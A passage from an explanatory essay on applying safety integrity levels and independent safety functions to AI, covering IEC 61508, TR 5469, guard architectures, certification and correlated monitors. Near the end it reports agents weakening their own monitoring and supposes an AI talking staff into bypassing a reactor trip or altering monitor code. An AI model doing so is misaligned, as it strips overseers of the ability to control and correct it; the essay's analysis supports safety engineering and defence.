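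Redmill also came across the claim that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". The claim seems to hold in the 10% row of the table, but only for random hardware failures, and in the 50% row it fails even for those. A British defense standard of the time allowed developers to combine components into a higher level, under strict rules about independence, but IEC 61508 had no general rule allowing this.

Defenders of SILs argue that software developers need a target, and that a more important function deserves more care even if nobody can measure the result. According to Redmill, the standards also included numbers in the expectation that better testing might one day make them measurable, and the numbers meanwhile give different industries a common reference. Other standards of the period gave no figures. The British car industry's guideline called for failures to be "extremely improbable" at its highest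 level, because nobody could measure such low rates with confidence.

The defenders make a good case for using SILs to decide how much effort a piece of software deserves, but that case doesn't support the claim that a particular program fails less than once in a thousand demands. The third edition partly addresses the critics' concerns. IEC (2026) lists, among the changes to the software part, a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that its developers have achieved.

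### Attacks on the safety system

In 2017, attackers placed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers of a petrochemical plant's safety instrumented system. The plant shut down, and the investigation uncovered the attack. A failure rate isn't useful in such a case, because the allocation formula assumes that the demand and the failure of the safety function are independent. An attacker who can reach both the control system and the safety system can disable the protection first and then cause the emergency. The standards don't discuss AI in this connection, but the formula would fail in the same way for an AI system that could tamper with its own safeguards.

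IEC's 2004 guide left precautions against unauthorized people out of the scope of IEC 61508. IEC 61511, the version for the process industry, now requires companies to assess security risks to their safety instrumented systems and design the systems to withstand those risks. The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, as summarized in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis but leaves protective measures to separate security standards.

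### Whether a learned model can earn a SIL

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software architecture techniques and marks it "NR", not recommended, for SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer may still use the technique by justifying it to the assessor. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the standard as advising against AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation either way at SIL 1, but the entry covers only AI used for fault correction.

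Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the entry as a warning against AI that reconfigures a control system after a fault, because this would make the system unpredictable. They consider a model that performs the function itself a separate case, and propose treating its mistakes as random failures that count toward the function's allowed failure rate. Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certifier TÜV Rheinland.

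Braband and Schäbe's example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurement follows a bell curve for each group, and the program estimates the center and width of both curves from samples. SIL 1 allows a PFD of up to 0.1, which Braband and Schäbe split equally between the hardware and the model. Of the model's 0.05, they allot 0.025 each to dangerous misclassification and to the chance that the true curves lie outside the limits estimated from the samples. They call the example academic because it assumes that the data follow bell curves. For a neural network with thousands of inputs, nobody knows the corresponding distribution.

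Testers could try to measure the error rate directly, without the theory. By the 3/p rule, about 60 error-free cases would support a rate below 0.05, and 60,000 would support a rate below half of the SIL 4 budget. Machine learning developers often use test sets larger than that. But for a low-demand function the relevant cases are emergencies, which are rare and differ from one another, so most of the 60,000 would have to come from simulation. Someone would then have to show that the simulation resembles real emergencies.

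A deeper problem with counting model errors as random is that a trained network normally gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are systematic faults that look random only because the inputs vary. If the plant switches to a new raw material, the error rate can jump although no part has worn out. Braband and Schäbe partly allow for this by requiring representative training data and similar environments for all copies of the system. They also note that one misclassified training example can cause the network to misclassify a whole region of similar cases. The usual remedy, a second channel, helps little if it contains a copy of the same model. Two different models trained on the same data may also share many errors, and there is no established figure for β in that case.

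*Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, a paper from the French industrial risk institute INERIS, concludes that the standard's framework does not suit algorithms as complex as those of machine learning. It suggests a new development lifecycle, a minimum of transparency, and evidence of robustness from formal verification, testing and new metrics. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, also finds a "gap" between AI and conventional good practice. Safety arguments have traditionally relied on proof that a system behaves deterministically and is safe in everything it does. The IET expects AI developers to need other arguments.

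The third edition will not close that gap by itself. Voting on the final text ended on November 13, 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. According to IEC (2026), the edition clarifies its scope with respect to AI and refers to outside guidance. The 2025 draft divided AI into technology classes by how far existing safety methods can deal with it. Part 1 was to apply directly to class I, the most tractable, and to class II only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That specification is also unfinished. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the draft of its third part in April 2026. According to a note in the draft of Part 1, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs AI of any class, so a chip could meet a SIL even if the model running on it does not.

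Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid the difficulty. In the first, the AI does nothing that could hurt anyone, so it needs no SIL. In the second, a conventional system checks every dangerous decision the AI makes and blocks the ones that would cause harm. That system is simple enough to assess and is built to the necessary SIL.

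## Proposals for independent safety functions and integrity levels in AI

A simple conventional system can block an AI's dangerous commands if engineers can say in advance which commands are dangerous. That is fairly easy for an AI that controls a heater but hard for an agent, an AI system that carries out whole tasks with tools such as email or a code editor. Published proposals now cover both cases, with more confidence about the heater.

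### Usage levels and technology classes

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts uses of AI by their connection to a safety function. The examples below use a hypothetical chemical reactor with a temperature trip, a device that cuts off the heating above a set limit.

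| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make automatic decisions | A model decides when to trip the heating |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | A model looks for faults in the trip's sensor |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions in the resulting function | A model helps to write the trip's software |
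| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model controls the heating, and so determines how often the trip must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model writes production reports on an isolated computer |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for class III. A single product can contain more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely class II or III.

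At level D, existing standards are enough for any class. At all other levels, the scheme has no route for class III and allows only models that stop learning before they go into service. ISO and IEC offer the scheme as an example. Usage levels are separate from integrity levels, since a model at level A1 could serve a SIL 1 or SIL 3 function.

The technical report contains no requirements, so a certifier cannot test a product against it. Its successor, the unfinished TS 22440, will have one part with requirements, one with guidance and one with examples. ISO/IEC had planned a single document but deleted that project in May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 includes conventional safety functions for systems that use AI. Engineers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards.

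### An AI that heats a reactor

Suppose that an AI controls the reactor's heating and gives a dangerous command once in two years on average. The company will tolerate one accident in 10,000 years. The temperature trip has its own sensor and its own relay, and the AI has no access to either. The trip then needs

PFD = (1 / 10,000) / (1 / 2) = 2 × 10⁻⁴

which is in the SIL 3 range.

The company then installs a new model that gets more product out of the reactor but errs ten times as often. Five dangerous commands a year put the trip into high-demand use, where the target is a rate of failure per hour. If the trip breaks, the next dangerous command will probably come before the yearly test, so nearly every failure of the trip leads to an accident. The trip may therefore fail no more often than the company will tolerate accidents:

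1 / (10,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour

This is still SIL 3, but near the strict end of that range. A single-channel trip tested yearly could have met the old target with about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is four times the new limit. An update to the AI has made the trip inadequate although nobody has changed the trip itself, and a manager who looks only at the SIL would not notice.

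The company could watch for this by counting trips. The chance of two or more dangerous commands in six months is about 3% with the old model and about 71% with the new one. Or the company could build the trip to the stricter target from the start. The safety calculation would then no longer depend on the AI's error rate, which brings the arrangement close to level D. A bad model would still cost money, because every trip interrupts production.

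The example is easy because one thermometer detects the danger, but the trip must still act early enough, since the vessel may keep getting hotter after the power goes off. TR 5469 says more generally that monitors must intervene while the system can still reach a safe state. If the limit is too tight, however, the AI ends up behaving like the limiter, and the company loses the benefit of using AI.

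### Guarding AI with components that people understand

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the general case for such guards. Engineers trust a critical system largely because they understand how it works, and nobody understands a neural network that well. Understanding also makes tests more informative. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. If studying the design has already made them 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test lets them expect about 10n more hours without a failure.

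Bloomfield and Rushby therefore place as little trust as possible in the AI and surround it with simpler systems. Their model is the nuclear power station, which has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds without stopping it, and a shutdown system. The plant relies on the shutdown system to meet its safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. In an AI version, the limitation system could use AI too, since its mistakes would put more demands on the shutdown system but would not disable it.

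The guard still has to detect the danger, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the main difficulty. Ordinary navigation equipment can tell whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, but recognizing a pedestrian usually takes machine learning. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had the same faulty information. Emergency brakes that do not use machine learning are easier to assess, but they miss some hazards and brake abruptly for nonexistent ones.

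### Agents without a thermometer

An agent that writes software or sends messages has no single variable like the reactor's temperature. A command to delete files can be routine or disastrous, depending on which files and what the user wanted. In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept that correct behavior is hard to specify and check for such agents. They expect that the checker will often need AI as well.

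In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the check among three independently certified layers, because the information it requires arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot that a caregiver sends to visit three rooms.

1. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intentions and the house rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that enters rooms during rest hours.
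2. The operational layer compares the plan with the current situation. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there.
3. The functional layer monitors the robot's movements while it carries out the plan.

Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability. That guarantee is the next layer's assumption, so the probabilities multiply along the chain:

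P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

If engineers know only the separate probabilities, they can still find the minimum share of safe tasks by adding the three chances of failure and subtracting the sum from one. Three layers at 99% each make at least 97% of tasks safe, so up to 30 in every 1,000 could be unsafe.

Each of the three layers deals with a different danger, so a failure in any one of them can be enough to cause harm. Redundant valves on a reactor are different, because either one can prevent the accident. The layers make the protection more complete, but each must be very reliable by itself, and existing tools are far from reliable enough. Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a rule-enforcement tool that prevents unsafe actions in over 90% of test cases with coding agents. Treated as a PFD, the corresponding failure rate barely meets SIL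 1, and only if the test cases resemble real use.

Bensalem and colleagues list several unsolved problems. An agent's runs are not independent, which makes the probabilities hard to estimate. The contracts can become invalid as conditions change, and the design doesn't yet cover several agents working together. Nobody has a complete method for turning informal instructions and policies into rules that software can check. The third layer suits robots best. For an agent that only sends email, it would have to become something like a limit on messages per hour.

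### Who could certify these functions

Existing certifiers could assess the reactor's trip without judging the AI, provided that the trip meets the stricter target. From January 20, 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will bar makers from certifying their own safety components if the components themselves have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A notified body, an assessment organization designated by a member state, must assess them instead. This wording clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service, but less clearly covers one whose learning has ended, which is the only kind that TR 5469 allows inside a safety function. The regulation covers machinery, so it won't apply to an agent that sends email.

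*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) identifies two obstacles to assigning AI a SIL. First, developers cannot quantify new kinds of failure, so they struggle to set a tolerable risk. Second, many methods used to justify confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification, do not carry over to learned models, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. A certifier also needs to know what the product is for. Khlaaf proposes that developers define an "operational design domain", the conditions under which the system should work, and assess the risks of each use separately. Aviation authorities likewise approve specific aircraft designs. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each harm, which a SIL calculation requires.

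Testing a finished model would give a certifier only part of the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes the safety cases proposed for advanced AI (assurance cases focused on safety) because they mostly argue that tests before release found no problem. Aerospace engineers argue from decisions they made throughout development, and tests are one step among many. A certifier who followed this practice would need access to the training process, which a developer may be reluctant to give.

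The certifier's independence matters too. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading it from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. They stress that a high grade does not show that the system is safe, because an independent auditor can still examine the wrong things.

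### Specifying the harm

No one can specify a safety function, or assign it a SIL, without first defining the harm. Some of the harm that agents do would not involve an error. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an AI working exactly as intended can help someone find and attack computer vulnerabilities.

The best reply is to define some of the harms. Conventional code can stop an agent from deleting a live database, sending messages to addresses outside the company or spending more than $500. The code doesn't need to analyze why the agent attempted the action, and engineers can test it like any other safety function. A false statement in a message to a permitted address would still get through. So integrity levels can apply to many of an agent's actions, but hardly to what it writes.

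### Finding a safe state

Turning off the reactor's heating makes it safe, but stopping a self-driving car may not be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby note that robotaxis in San Francisco have repeatedly got in the way of emergency services. An agent that stops halfway through reorganizing a database can leave it unusable, and nobody can recall a message once the recipient has read it.

Designers can often create a safe state where none exists. Database software can treat a series of changes as one transaction and undo them all if any step fails. A mail server can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes to give a monitor time to act, just as guard locking keeps a press's guard closed until the ram has stopped. These measures slow the system down, and they do not work for actions that are useful only if they take effect immediately, such as a trade on a stock exchange.

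### Monitors that share the AI's weaknesses

When a second AI watches the first for dangers, both may miss the same ones, because some situations are hard for every system. No feasible test can establish that two systems fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the error rates and claim that two systems that each miss one danger in 10,000 will together miss only one in 100 million.

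Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the common-cause model from reliability engineering to AI auditors. If n auditors make correlated mistakes, with correlation ρ, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were not watching for dangerous commands, so the figure is only a rough guide. For an auditor from the same model family as the system it checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of misses have a shared cause, but this is an assumption and not a measurement.

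Adding a different kind of monitor, such as a conventional program, a human reviewer or a simpler model that people have more reason to trust, helps more than adding copies of the same one. The monitors' errors will still be somewhat correlated, because even reviewers with nothing in common can overlook the same difficult case. It therefore seems reasonable to use AI monitors as nuclear plants use the limitation system, to reduce how often a last safeguard has to act, and not to multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent.

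### A system that works against its safeguard

A safeguard's failure rate means little if whoever causes the danger can also disable the safeguard, as in the Triton attack. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. A monitor's success rate on agents that leave it alone is weak evidence of how well it works on agents that tamper with it.

Separating the trip from the AI restores much of the meaning of the trip's failure rate. If the reactor's AI cannot change the trip's settings, cut its power or find out when technicians have taken it out of service, the worst it can do is give dangerous commands all the time. A trip built to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour already allows for that. This holds only while people keep the trip in place. Workers often bypass safeguards that slow them down, even unprompted, and an AI that can talk to the staff could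 suggest bypassing the trip.

Separating a software agent from its monitor is harder, because the agent may run on the same network as the monitor and have permission to change code there. Testers can instruct an AI to attack the monitor and count how often it succeeds. The result applies to the AI they tested and becomes outdated when a more capable model is available.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

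Safety functions protect against dangers that someone has foreseen. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many major accidents, including Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, at least partly to unexpected interactions among components that worked as specified. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about control systems that contain AI.

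For example, suppose the reactor's trip resets automatically once the vessel has cooled, and the AI aims for maximum output. The AI heats the vessel to the limit, the trip cuts the power, the vessel cools, and the AI starts again. After hundreds of cycles, a weld cracks from fatigue. The trip worked every time, so calculating its PFD would not have predicted the accident.

Barrett and colleagues recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Their guide for AI so far covers only a simple control loop, not groups of agents or self-modifying systems. For the reactor, such an analysis could lead to a rule that a person must inspect the vessel and reset the trip after each shutdown. Engineers could then give the device that enforces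 this rule its own SIL, but they would first have to discover the cycle.
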